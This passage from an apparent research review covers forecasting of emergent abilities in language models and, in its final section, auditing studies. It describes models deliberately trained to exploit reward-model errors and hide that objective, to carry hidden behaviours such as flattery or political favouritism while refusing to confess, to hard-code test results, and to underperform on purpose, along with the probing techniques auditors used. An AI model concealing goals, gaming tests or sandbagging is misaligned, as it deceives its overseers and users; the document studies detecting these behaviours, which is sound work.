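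A measure that improves smoothly doesn't necessarily predict when accuracy will rise. Wei and colleagues looked at loss on six of the emergent BIG-Bench tasks. Loss improved in models whose accuracy was still at chance, but they couldn't tell from the loss curve when accuracy would start to rise. On three tasks with written answers, they also tried measures that give partial credit, and the jumps remained. But Schaeffer's team counts one of these measures, a version of ROUGE, among those that can distort progress.

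The best evidence for real thresholds comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion weights, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 benchmarks. Models with the same loss scored about the same, regardless of their size or how long they were trained.

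On eight benchmarks, scores improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four, all models scored at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. Two of these four are sets of exam questions, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese. The other two are GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, and a Chinese translation of it. The threshold is the same for multiple-choice and written answers, and in both languages.

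The multiple-choice format alone can't explain the threshold, because scores on RACE, a reading test in a similar format, improved from the start. Du and colleagues think the four benchmarks are harder. But in the Chinchilla family, the smaller models failed even multiple-choice questions that required no knowledge.

Du's team therefore redefined an emergent ability as one that is absent at higher loss and present at lower loss. This explains why a smaller model can outperform a larger one. LLaMA with 13 billion weights scores higher on MMLU than GPT-3 with 175 billion, after training on more text with better filtering. But a loss threshold of 2.2 applies only to models trained on the same text with the same tokenizer, since other text may be easier or harder to predict.

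To answer the objection about scoring, Du's team also measured the probability their models assigned to the correct option on MMLU and C-Eval. This continuous measure stayed flat and then rose at the same threshold. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in different models on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge.

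The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but Du's team warns that a better Brier score doesn't always mean better performance on the task. Consider a question with four options. For each question, the score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. A model that puts all its probability on a random option scores 0 when it is right and 2 when it is wrong, for an average of

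0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 2 = 1.5.

A model that gives every option a probability of 0.25 scores

(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75.

The second model's Brier score is half the first's, even though its probabilities carry no more information about the answers. Wei's team found that larger models gave less extreme probabilities on the team's multiple-choice tasks, so some of the smooth progress that Schaeffer's team found in LaMDA may also come from less extreme probabilities.

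*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures of small models, including word length and vocabulary use. This is further evidence that not every jump is an artefact of scoring, but it is not direct evidence about larger models.

A score that pools easy and hard questions can also hide smoother progress within each group. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends checking a claimed jump with other metrics, on separate groups of questions, with different prompts, and against the mechanism inside the model. The MMLU threshold still appears with other metrics. Researchers can't check the mechanism from outputs alone, because a model above the threshold could be using a new mechanism or using the same one more reliably.

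### Why a falling loss doesn't settle the score

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer and others asked why researchers can predict loss so well but specific abilities so badly.

Part of the difficulty is that training loss is an average over all the text. A smooth average could hide many separate jumps, as the quantisation model assumes, and the loss on one exam question may not follow the average.

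Multiple-choice tests add a further problem, which is the probability on the wrong options. Loss depends only on the probability of the right token, but the model's choice also depends on the probabilities of its competitors. Here are two invented models answering the same question:

| | Probability of the right option | Probability of the strongest wrong option | Loss on the right option | Choice |
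|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.10 | 0.08 | 2.30 | Right |
| Larger model | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.61 | Wrong |

The larger model has a lower loss but a worse score. This can easily happen in practice, because a model that learns which answers are plausible will raise the probability of plausible wrong answers too. To predict accuracy, a researcher would have to predict how the probability of every option changes on each question.

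Wei and colleagues saw a similar pattern on three emergent multiple-choice tasks. As LaMDA grew, its average loss fell on both right and wrong options. The two losses diverged only at a certain model size, where accuracy also rose substantially. A researcher who had tracked only the right options would have seen steady progress well before the models could distinguish right options from wrong ones.

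Checking the competing options takes grey-box access.

### Forecasts from fine-tuned models

Abilities that no available model has are the hardest to forecast. Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning can help. When they fine-tuned models on a task, the ability appeared in weaker models than it did with a few examples in the prompt, and more fine-tuning data made it appear in weaker models still. By measuring how this shift depends on the amount of data, they could estimate how capable a model would need to be to show the ability with almost no fine-tuning data.

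Their method has two formulas. The first describes a score that stays flat until loss L falls below a threshold E, and then rises in a straight line:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

B is the score at chance and A is the slope. The second, which they call an emergence law, describes how the threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

E = k × (log D)^α + C

They fit A, B, k, α and C together to the results of many fine-tuning runs, and then set D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt. In an invented example with α = 1 for simplicity, a model acquires the ability at a loss of 2.2 after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, 2.1 on 1,000 and 2.0 on 100. Each tenfold cut in the data lowers the threshold by 0.1, so the forecast is that models will do the task from a five-example prompt once their loss falls below about 1.87.

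Snell's team tested this on OpenLLaMA, an open family with 3, 7 and 13 billion weights. They fitted the law only to checkpoints of the smallest model, which was at or near chance on all four test tasks, and used the larger two to check the forecasts. Every forecast was within 0.1 nats of the true threshold. They then discarded the later checkpoints to see how early they could have made a successful forecast:

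| Task | Compute of the first model with the ability, relative to the models used for the forecast |
|---|---|
| MMLU exam questions | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K maths problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA, judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

Four times the compute roughly corresponds to a model twice the size trained on twice as much text, so the best of these forecasts extend one doubling of model size ahead. Snell's team contrasts this with OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4, which started from models with a thousandth of the compute but concerned abilities those smaller models already had. The GSM8K results are also slightly inconsistent, because one forecast between two successful ones narrowly failed.

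They made one forecast that nobody has checked. The 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model solved only 0.16% of the problems in APPS, a difficult programming benchmark. After fine-tuning all three sizes of Llama 2, they predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion weights, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. A model of that size would have a loss only 0.15 nats lower than the 70-billion-weight model's. At this scale, a forecast that is off by 0.1 nats, which they count as a success, could therefore be far off in model size.

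To use this method, a researcher needs a series of checkpoints, their loss, and permission to fine-tune them, but not direct access to weights or activations. Checkpoints from one training run can replace a family of models of different sizes, because models with the same loss perform about equally well whatever their size, even after fine-tuning. A company could in principle offer all this through an interface, although Snell's team worked with open models.

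As with persona vectors, someone has to name the ability first. The researcher also needs a test for it and at least a few hundred training examples. Snell's team suspects that the method may work less well for tasks that combine many skills, such as the tasks AI agents do. They don't know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It may speed up a change inside the model or bring out an ability the model already has. In the second case, the weaker model is less harmless than its prompted score suggests, which an auditor would want to know. Researchers would have to examine the model's internals to tell which explanation is right.

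### Small experiments as forecasts of large runs

Forecasting could take much less compute if the smallest models followed the same scaling laws as large ones. Many researchers doubt that they do, because laws fitted to models with fewer than 100 million weights have often failed. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, attribute these failures mainly to hyperparameters, the settings of the training procedure such as the learning rate. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million weights and tested them on models with up to 268 million.

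No scaling law was visible with 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size. With 64 it was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are much more sensitive to their settings than larger ones. At 4 million weights, 7.9% of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Trying only a few combinations therefore makes small models look worse than they are, which distorts the scaling curve.

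Such a search is feasible because training compute grows with the square of model size when the amount of training text grows in proportion to the model. Training one model with a billion weights takes as much compute as training 1,024 models with 34 million weights each, or 65,536 models with 4 million each.

Long-range forecasts still failed, even with careful tuning. A scaling law has the form

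loss = ε + ζ/p^ι + η/d^κ,

where p is the number of weights, d is the amount of data, and ε is the irreducible loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Small models are so far from this limit that they barely constrain ε. The following example, with invented numbers, shows two curves that match at both small sizes. The first has no irreducible loss and the second has an irreducible loss of 1.

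| Weights | First curve | Second curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 32 million | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 256 million | 1.13 | 1.25 |
| 16 billion | 0.63 | 1.06 |

Lourie and colleagues saw this when they fitted laws to separate samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes. The fits agreed near the data and diverged further out. The same problem affected a comparison of two transformer designs, one that rescales activations before each attention module and MLP and one that rescales them afterwards. The first design did better at the sizes they tested. The second appeared to overtake it at some much larger size if they let each design have its own irreducible loss, but not if they assumed the same irreducible loss for both. They preferred the first design, which is now standard, because it was also easier to tune.

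Developers could not predict a model's abilities from its loss alone, even if they could forecast the loss perfectly. Lourie and others found in 2025 that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. The 2026 study relies instead on the finding that models trained on the same data have the same abilities at the same loss, whatever their size or architecture. A developer can therefore use small models to choose the design that reaches a given loss with the least compute, without knowing what the finished model will be able to do. This no longer works when the developer changes the training data, because two models with equal loss may then have different abilities.

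## Forecasting from mechanisms what larger models will learn

To predict a model's abilities from its forecast loss, researchers need a theory of what a model learns when its loss falls. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models learn in indivisible units called quanta. A quantum might be a single fact or a procedure for continuing a numbered list. If the theory is right, forecasting a larger model's abilities means predicting which quanta it will have that smaller models lack.

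### From separate skills to a smooth curve

The theory rests on three assumptions:

1. Predicting text breaks down into a large number of quanta. A model has either learned a quantum or it hasn't, and its performance depends only on which ones it has learned.
2. Models learn the most frequently used quanta first. A larger model therefore has all the quanta of a smaller one, plus some rarer ones.
3. The frequencies follow a power law. If k is a quantum's rank, the share of tokens that need it is pₖ = k^−(α+1) / Z, where α is a positive number and Z makes the shares add up to one.

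Suppose that every token needs exactly one quantum, and that a model without it has c extra nats of loss on that token. A model that has learned the first n quanta has this extra loss only on tokens that need a later one:

excess loss = c × (pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + pₙ₊₃ + …)

When n is large, the sum of k^−(α+1) over all the later ranks is close to the area under the curve x^−(α+1) from n to infinity, which is n^−α / α. This gives

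excess loss ≈ (c / αZ) × n^−α,

so the excess loss is proportional to n^−α. If α is 0.5, a model with 100 quanta lacks the one it needs for 7.6% of tokens. With 200 quanta the figure is 5.4%, and with 400 it is 3.8%. Each doubling leaves 2^−0.5, or 71%, of the excess loss.

Real language models improve much more slowly. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 across the six smallest of seven Pythia models. They left out the largest because it didn't fit the curve. At that rate, doubling the number of quanta leaves 94% of the excess loss, and halving the excess loss would take about 4,200 times as many quanta.

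Michaud and colleagues assume that each quantum takes up the same number of weights, so a model twice as large learns twice as many quanta. They also assume that a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn each quantum. The rarest quantum it can learn from D examples then has a rank proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), and excess loss falls as D^−(α/(α+1)). With α at 0.5, doubling the data leaves 79% of the excess loss. They compared this relation with published scaling studies but found the results too messy to support or contradict it.

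Later researchers have adapted the theory. In the original version, model size and data each limit the number of quanta separately. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) derives a version in which the two limit it jointly, so a larger model helps more when there is more unique text to train on. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses the same assumptions to explain why a more expressive architecture can reach a lower loss on the same budget.

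The theory also explains how a model can gain a skill suddenly while its loss curve stays smooth. With α at 0.5, only about one token in 83,000 needs the 1,000th quantum. If learning it lowers the loss on those tokens by 2 nats, the model becomes much better at one skill, but its average loss falls by only about 0.00002 nats. Induction heads are an exception because repetition is common in text, so learning them lowers the average loss noticeably.

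A benchmark, by contrast, can isolate a single skill. A model's score should jump if all the questions depend on one quantum, or on several of similar frequency, and rise steadily if they depend on quanta of very different frequencies. This would explain both patterns in BIG-Bench, but only in hindsight, because nobody knew beforehand which quanta each task needed.

### Tests in a toy problem and in Pythia

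Michaud and colleagues first checked that learning can work this way. They built a problem with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies follow a power law with α = 0.4. Each input has 100 task bits and 500 control bits, one of which is on to identify the subtask. Each subtask has its own set of three task bits, and the network has to classify their sum as even or odd. If the bits are 1, 0 and 1, the sum is 2 and the answer is "even".

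Networks with one hidden layer learned more subtasks as they grew from 10 to 500 neurons, roughly in order of frequency. They failed each subtask below a rough threshold size and solved it above that size, yet the average loss followed a smooth power law.

The details fit less well. A subtask half as common should take twice as many training steps to learn, but it took only about 1.75 times as many. Results across network sizes were also noisy, and Michaud and colleagues suspect that the random starting weights partly determine which subtasks a network learns. The experiment shows that the mechanism can produce a scaling law when the data have the right structure, but it can't show that ordinary text has this structure.

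The evidence from text is mixed. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of the Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. If each token depended on one quantum, its loss should drop at a single model size. Some tokens behaved like this, but the loss on most tokens dropped at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues called the first kind monogenic and the second polygenic, terms from genetics, because they thought a polygenic token depends on many quanta.

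That interpretation makes the theory hard to refute, because enough small jumps can add up to any smooth curve. Michaud and colleagues concede that it might be simpler to treat learning as smooth. Even the sharp drops could be noise, because the team trained only one model of each size.

They also looked for candidate quanta inside a model. For this they used the gradient of the loss on each token, which has one number per weight. If a model uses the same component to predict two tokens, the two gradients should point in similar directions. Their method has three steps:

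1. Take 10,000 tokens that the smallest of the Pythia models predicts correctly and with confidence, leaving out those it could simply copy from earlier in the text.
2. Compute the gradient for each token and the angle between every pair of gradients.
3. Use a clustering algorithm to sort the tokens into groups with similar gradients, for example 400 groups.

Many of the groups made sense. One contained the next number in various numerical sequences, so its tokens followed a common rule even though the numbers differed. Another, from a model trained on children's stories, contained the comma after phrases such as "One day".

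If these groups are quanta, their sizes should follow the same power law as the loss. On a logarithmic graph of size against rank, the expected slope was −1.08 and the measured slope was −1.24. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the two slopes agree within the error. But α is only 0.083, and an uncertainty more than twice that size is too large to distinguish a good fit from a poor one. The same method gave about −1.1 on the toy problem, where the true slope is −1.4.

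The clusters are evidence that a small model reuses the same computations for similar predictions, but they are weaker evidence that their frequencies follow the right law. The method also required too much computation to apply to the larger Pythia models, so it provides no evidence on whether a larger model keeps a smaller one's quanta and adds to them, the assumption that matters most for forecasting.

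### Which quantum comes next, and when

In principle, as Michaud and colleagues suggest, a forecaster could estimate how often a skill would help to predict the training text and use that to work out how large a model has to be to learn it. But the forecaster would first need to know what the skill is. Gradient clustering can't identify a skill the model hasn't learned yet, because it starts from tokens the model already predicts well.

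*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) similarly objects that researchers can find quanta only after a model has learned them, and that the quanta they find often don't correspond to interpretable skills. It also criticizes the theory for usually treating quanta as independent. If one skill builds on another, a rare prerequisite could delay the learning of a skill that the text often requires.

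*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) supports the third assumption by deriving the power law of frequencies from a model of the data instead of assuming it. But its results suggest that networks learn many quanta gradually and in parallel, rather than one after another.

When a model learns something depends on more than how often it appears in the training text. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on a problem in which each output bit depends on a fixed set of input bits. The models could always learn patterns that involved very few or nearly all of the inputs. Patterns in between became harder to learn as the input grew, and with 32 input bits the models could not learn them. When the researchers biased the attention heads towards the right inputs, the models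 learned a version of the task almost at once. Two skills that are equally common in the training text could therefore appear at very different times.

Chance also affects whether and when a model learns a skill. Baherwani and colleagues tested ten training runs at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, on repeating a sequence of numbers. The larger models learned to do this earlier on average, but runs of the same size learned it at different times. Some of the smaller models never learned it, while all ten runs at 160 million weights and all ten at 410 million did. A forecast for a single run would therefore have to be a probability.

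The team copied attention patterns from the first checkpoint that had the ability into the checkpoint before it, to find out what had changed. Replacing the patterns of the 16 most important heads was enough for the earlier checkpoint to show the ability, so it had lacked little besides the right attention patterns. Nobody could have used this experiment to forecast the ability, though, because it required patterns from a model that already had it.

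### Features of large models in smaller ones

If larger models keep what smaller ones have learned, researchers should be able to match the internals of one to the other. In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) traced features of the 12-billion-weight Pythia model back through nine smaller sizes. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 512 features on the model's activations for about 26,000 exam questions, and allowed only one feature to be active per question. A language model then gave the features labels such as "Newton's Laws Applications" and "Legal Decision-Making Criteria". The researchers kept the features whose labels best predicted when they were active.

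The models range in width from 128 to 5,120, so the autoencoder can't take the smaller models' activations as input directly. Sawmya and colleagues rotated each smaller model's activations into the larger model's space to match the larger model's activations as closely as possible, then counted how many of the labelled features became active.

| Size of model | Share of the largest model's labelled features that were active |
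|---|---|
| Below 200 million weights | Under 5% |
| 410 million | About 95% |
| 2.8 billion and above | Over 98% |

In these results, nearly all the subject knowledge that the features represent appears between 160 and 410 million weights, but the method may have produced much of this jump. Sawmya and colleagues also measured how well the rotation preserved the similarities between questions. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the score was 0.34 for the smallest model, rose sharply from 410 million weights and passed 0.95 at 2.8 billion. A feature may therefore look absent from a small model because the rotation misplaced it. Because only one feature is active per question, even a slight misplacement can replace the right feature with another.

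Their results for training time and layers give further reason for caution. When they applied the autoencoder to earlier checkpoints of the 12-billion-weight model, the share of active features fell by 32 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, then rose by 56 points in the next 10,000. Features from the earliest layers mostly became inactive in the middle layers and partly returned in the last ones. A feature can evidently disappear from this measurement without the model permanently losing the information. Training a separate probe for each subject on each model would be a better way to find out what the small models have learned.

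*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) measures how similar each model's activations are for different emotions, then compares these patterns between models. The correlation was highest, at 0.919, between Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights. These two models therefore arrange emotions in much the same way, but this doesn't show that they have the same individual features.

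None of these figures measures what share of a small model's features recur in a larger one. That share would be hard to interpret, because two dictionaries for the same model can differ. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), only 59.7% of the features found for a Gemini model and 66.4% of those for a Nemotron model had a match in every larger dictionary. If two models of different sizes had a 60% overlap, the mismatch might therefore come more from the dictionaries than from the models.

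It is even less clear what the larger models add. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports 433 interpretable features in a Qwen model with half a billion weights and 14,022 in a Llama model with 8 billion, about 32 times as many in a model 16 times the size. The two models come from different families, so size may not explain the difference, and a count doesn't show which features are new. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* found that larger dictionaries contain about as many broad features as smaller ones and a longer tail of specific ones. If larger models differ from smaller ones in the same way, which nobody has shown, most of what they add would be rare and specific, as the quantisation model implies.

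Circuits pose a similar problem. Simple ones use the same kinds of components across Pythia sizes, but circuits get harder to match between models as the gap in size widens. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) tested a method that maps a circuit found in one model onto another. It worked best between Llama 3 models that were close in size. Forecasting requires mapping from a smaller model to a larger one, which was often harder than mapping from a larger model to a smaller one.

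Studying more models would help separate the effects of size from those of everything that changes with it. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), size accounted for 92.3% of the variance in measures of how circuits function. The study covers five models, which is too few, according to the paper, to distinguish size from baseline performance or from the number of redundant pathways.

### Four kinds of success

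Claims that interpretability can predict what models learn often combine four achievements of very different difficulty. The evidence for them supports roughly these grades:

| Claim | Small models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a sudden gain afterwards | Strong | Moderate, for a few simple abilities |
| Detecting it under way | Moderate | Weak |
| Predicting when it will come | Moderate, for one ability | Weak, for the same ability |
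| Predicting which new ability will come | None found | None found |

Explanations after the event are strongest for the addition networks, where researchers knew the whole algorithm, and for induction heads in small models.

Detection means noticing an internal change during training. Progress measures could detect such a change only for a mechanism that someone already understands, and researchers have tested the local learning coefficient mainly on finished runs. Barez and colleagues report another case in which a model's internals changed before its behavior. Zucchet and colleagues found that circuits for recalling facts formed while a model's factual knowledge was on a plateau, before it improved rapidly.

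*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) suggests that some features that become very important later can be identified early in training. Its evidence is correlational and comes from Pythia models of two sizes.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, went further and predicted when an ability would appear. He used the fact that an induction head depends on a previous-token head. He trained 30 two-layer transformers, differing only in random seed, on an artificial language and set an alarm to go off when the previous-token head reached a certain strength. In the median run, the alarm went off 975 steps (about 15% of the training run) before the model could copy repeated sequences.

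The alarms went off in almost exactly the order in which the runs learned to copy. Training loss ranked the runs equally well, but its best threshold gave a median warning of only 50 steps, when the jump had practically begun.

Howe then fixed his rule and tested it on new runs. The forecast was that copying would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. This was right for all ten runs of a wider model and for nine of ten in a new artificial language. The rule would have failed at other training speeds, because halving the learning rate more than doubled the delay. He replaced the fixed delay with a proportion:

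arrival ≈ 1.19 × step of the alarm

An alarm at step 5,000 would predict an arrival at about step 5,950. Howe set a range around this estimate in advance, and the arrival fell within it in all five new runs, which used a learning rate he hadn't used before.

This is a forecast from internals, which Barez and colleagues found to be rare. But it concerns a single ability in very small models, and Howe worked alone and registered his predictions only in his own public code repository. He found that the previous-token head also appeared before copying in Pythia and in two generations of Olmo. But all the Pythia models he checked learned to copy at the same point, so he couldn't use them to test whether the method predicts differences between runs.

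Researchers can sometimes predict when a mechanism will form in a larger model without examining any model's internals. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) found that a simple equation using batch size and context size predicts when induction heads form, regardless of model size. This seems to conflict with Baherwani and colleagues' finding that larger models learn to repeat a sequence earlier. Both findings could be right, because an induction head may form before it is strong enough to make the correct token the model's top prediction.

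All these methods, like the fine-tuning forecasts by Snell and colleagues, start from an ability that someone has already identified. In *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, Kendiukhov (2025) describes predicting abilities as a main reason to study how models develop. But a limited search found no case in which researchers used a smaller model's internals to predict a specific ability that a larger model would gain, and published the prediction before anyone trained the larger model.

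### Mechanisms that small models lack

The main obstacle is that small models may lack the mechanisms that larger models will learn, so researchers can't find them there. For example, a one-layer transformer with ordinary attention has no induction heads. If large models acquire dangerous abilities through new mechanisms, even a complete explanation of every smaller model might not describe those mechanisms.

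A reasonable reply is that models assemble new mechanisms from parts, which may already exist in smaller models. Kendiukhov describes a progression in transformers without MLPs. With no layers, a model can learn only which token tends to follow which. With one layer, it can also use a token from further back. With two, it can combine heads from different layers into an induction head. Someone who had found the parts in smaller models might have guessed what a model with another layer could do with them.

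Howe's experiments show why that guess would be risky. He designed a second artificial language in which attending to the previous token is useful even without induction, and trained ten models in a way that prevented them from learning induction. The previous-token head formed in all ten, so treating it as a sign that induction was coming would have produced ten false alarms. Howe eliminated these by also requiring some early improvement in copying, but a forecaster can do this only if they know which behaviour to test.

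A model can also lack part of a mechanism until the whole mechanism is useful. Howe trained ten models on text with no repetition in the first language he used, and none formed a previous-token head. If a mechanism doesn't help a small model, training may not produce its parts, and researchers would see no warning. Howe says that most abilities of concern have no known precursor.

Researchers could test the reply by looking for parts of the multiple-choice circuit in the 7-billion-weight Chinchilla model, which couldn't do the task. They could look for similar cases in open model families by comparing the largest model that fails a task with the smallest that succeeds.

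Finding such precursors afterwards would still only explain an ability, not predict it. To test prediction, researchers would have to publish the parts they had found in smaller models, along with the abilities they did and didn't expect, before training the larger model. They would also need several runs, because chance affects what a model learns. Howe could do all this on a single consumer graphics card. A developer of frontier models usually has only one run at the largest size, and no comparison runs in which the ability was impossible. Howe recommends that developers collect such runs at sizes they can afford.

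Forecasting requires white-box access to the smaller models, preferably with checkpoints, and knowledge of the data and settings planned for the larger model. Outsiders can get most of this for open suites such as Pythia and Olmo. For a frontier model, only the developer has this access and information before training begins, so outsiders could judge a forecast only if the developer published it in advance.

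## Audits of the same model with different access

An auditor only has to find out whether a model has a particular flaw, without forecasting anything or explaining the whole network. To measure how much access this takes, researchers can plant a flaw in a model and have people with different access look for it.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They taught a language model about errors in reward models, which automatically score answers during training, then trained it to exploit some of these errors and to conceal this objective when questioned. Four teams who knew nothing about the objective then investigated the model, and three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the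 successful teams had the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed had only an API, an interface for sending prompts and receiving answers.

Between them, the successful teams used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, and searches of the training data. These are examples, respectively, of white-box techniques, black-box techniques and training data analysis, the three kinds of auditing technique that the survey *AI Deception* (2025) distinguishes.

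The game can't show whether the weights or the data made the difference, because the successful teams had both. Searching the data doesn't require the weights, and it may be unusually effective here because the training text describes the errors the model exploits. There were also only four teams, so if access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there would be a one in four chance that it was the API team. A better test would add teams with only the weights and teams with only the data, and have several teams for each kind of access.

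### The argument that black-box access is too little

A year before the game, Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Auditors can't try every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter and will probably miss a failure with a rare trigger. A developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying problem. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, because its explanations often don't match how it reached its answers.

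With white-box access, auditors can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail. They can also alter the model's activations, which may reveal a failure even if nobody has found an input that triggers it. Fine-tuning on a few examples can restore harmful abilities that safety training had only hidden.

Casper and colleagues also think that white-box access could provide evidence that a flaw is absent. For example, an auditor might want to know whether a model adapts its answers to a user's politics. The only evidence black-box tests can give that it doesn't is more examples in which its answers don't adapt. It would be better evidence if no classifier could tell from the activations whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, because the model can't act on information it doesn't have. In practice, though, a capable model that is given the statement "I'm a conservative"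 will almost certainly represent that fact, whether or not it adapts its answers. The auditor would then have to find out whether the information affects the answers, which is much harder.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that audits need at least black-box access, because black-box tests show how the system actually behaves, work on any kind of model, and carry fewer risks than deeper access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view that black-box access alone is not enough.

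An auditor with greater access can still use every technique that works with less, so in principle greater access can only help. Later studies have measured how much the available techniques help an auditor with limited time, which a list of those techniques doesn't show.

### 56 models with hidden behaviours

Human auditing games are hard to repeat, because people who have learned the answer can't play again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They trained each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess, for a total of 56 models.

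The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool.

| Tool in addition to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text with no chat format | 58.0% |
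| Writing the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer whose opening words the auditor has chosen | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box, and they do well because a second model writes many varied prompts for them. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

White-box tools helped the agent only on some models. On models trained with documents and the milder method of discouraging confessions, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with example conversations and the same milder method, they made almost no difference. On models trained with the stricter method, which also penalised confessions directly, the agent did three or four percentage points worse with the tools.

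One model was sceptical of AI regulation only when specific laws came up. The agent found this in 1 of 16 audits with ordinary chat, and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features for AI governance and criticism of government. It succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, but in 15 with each of two black-box tools. No white-box tool helped the agent find the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers. But when the model had to write users' messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent followed up on this clue.

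These results count against the idea that white-box access gives auditors a large advantage by default, but they don't refute the argument made by Casper and colleagues. The agent often failed to use good evidence. In a model that cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results, the autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A more capable auditor might have connected the feature to the cheating. The agent also had no access to the training data, which may have been decisive in the game with human teams.

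The best black-box tools also need more than a chat window, because the auditor must be able to write the start of the model's answer or remove the chat format altogether. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) count these options as black-box in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, but call some of them non-standard. Two audits with "black-box access" may therefore differ a great deal in what the auditor can try.

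Cywiński and colleagues got a similar ranking in simpler games. They trained models to keep a secret, such as a particular word or the user's gender, while using it in their answers. Starting the model's answer with words like "My secret is:" was among the most effective techniques. White-box methods consistently helped a second model guess the secret, but by less. But Sheshadri and colleagues describe another game in which black-box access failed. In that game, Taylor and colleagues (2025) asked auditors to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

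### Access, data and computing power varied together

An auditor who can't get deeper access may still be able to collect more data or use more computing power. Goyal and colleagues measured how far one of these can replace another. They trained probes, in this case small neural networks, to do three auditing tasks, and varied three things at once:

- how much of the audited model the probe could see, from its output alone to its scores or probabilities and then its hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output
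- how many queries to the audited model it could use
- how many weights the probe itself had, as a measure of computing power

Each combination was run 64 times with different random seeds. If two combinations give equally good audits, an auditor can substitute one resource for another.

#### Fairness

The fairness task was to estimate the average gap in how a classifier treats two groups. If it approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 0.15. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps and allowed the probes 4 to 100 queries per estimate.

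More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, at least for probes with 10,000 weights or more. Larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Access to the classifier's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, as one would expect, because the gap is defined entirely by the outputs. In the example above, an auditor who compares approval rates for 50 people from each group will typically be off by about 0.1, and sampling four times as many people would halve that error. Looking inside the classifier does little to reduce this sampling error.

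#### Manipulated answers

In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes reports the model's response to an input other than the one the auditor sent. The developer picks a similar input for which the model gives the opposite answer with about the same confidence.

For this task and the next, Goyal and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case, such as a lie, than to a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose three lies score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two honest replies score 0.5 and 0.3. The lie scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

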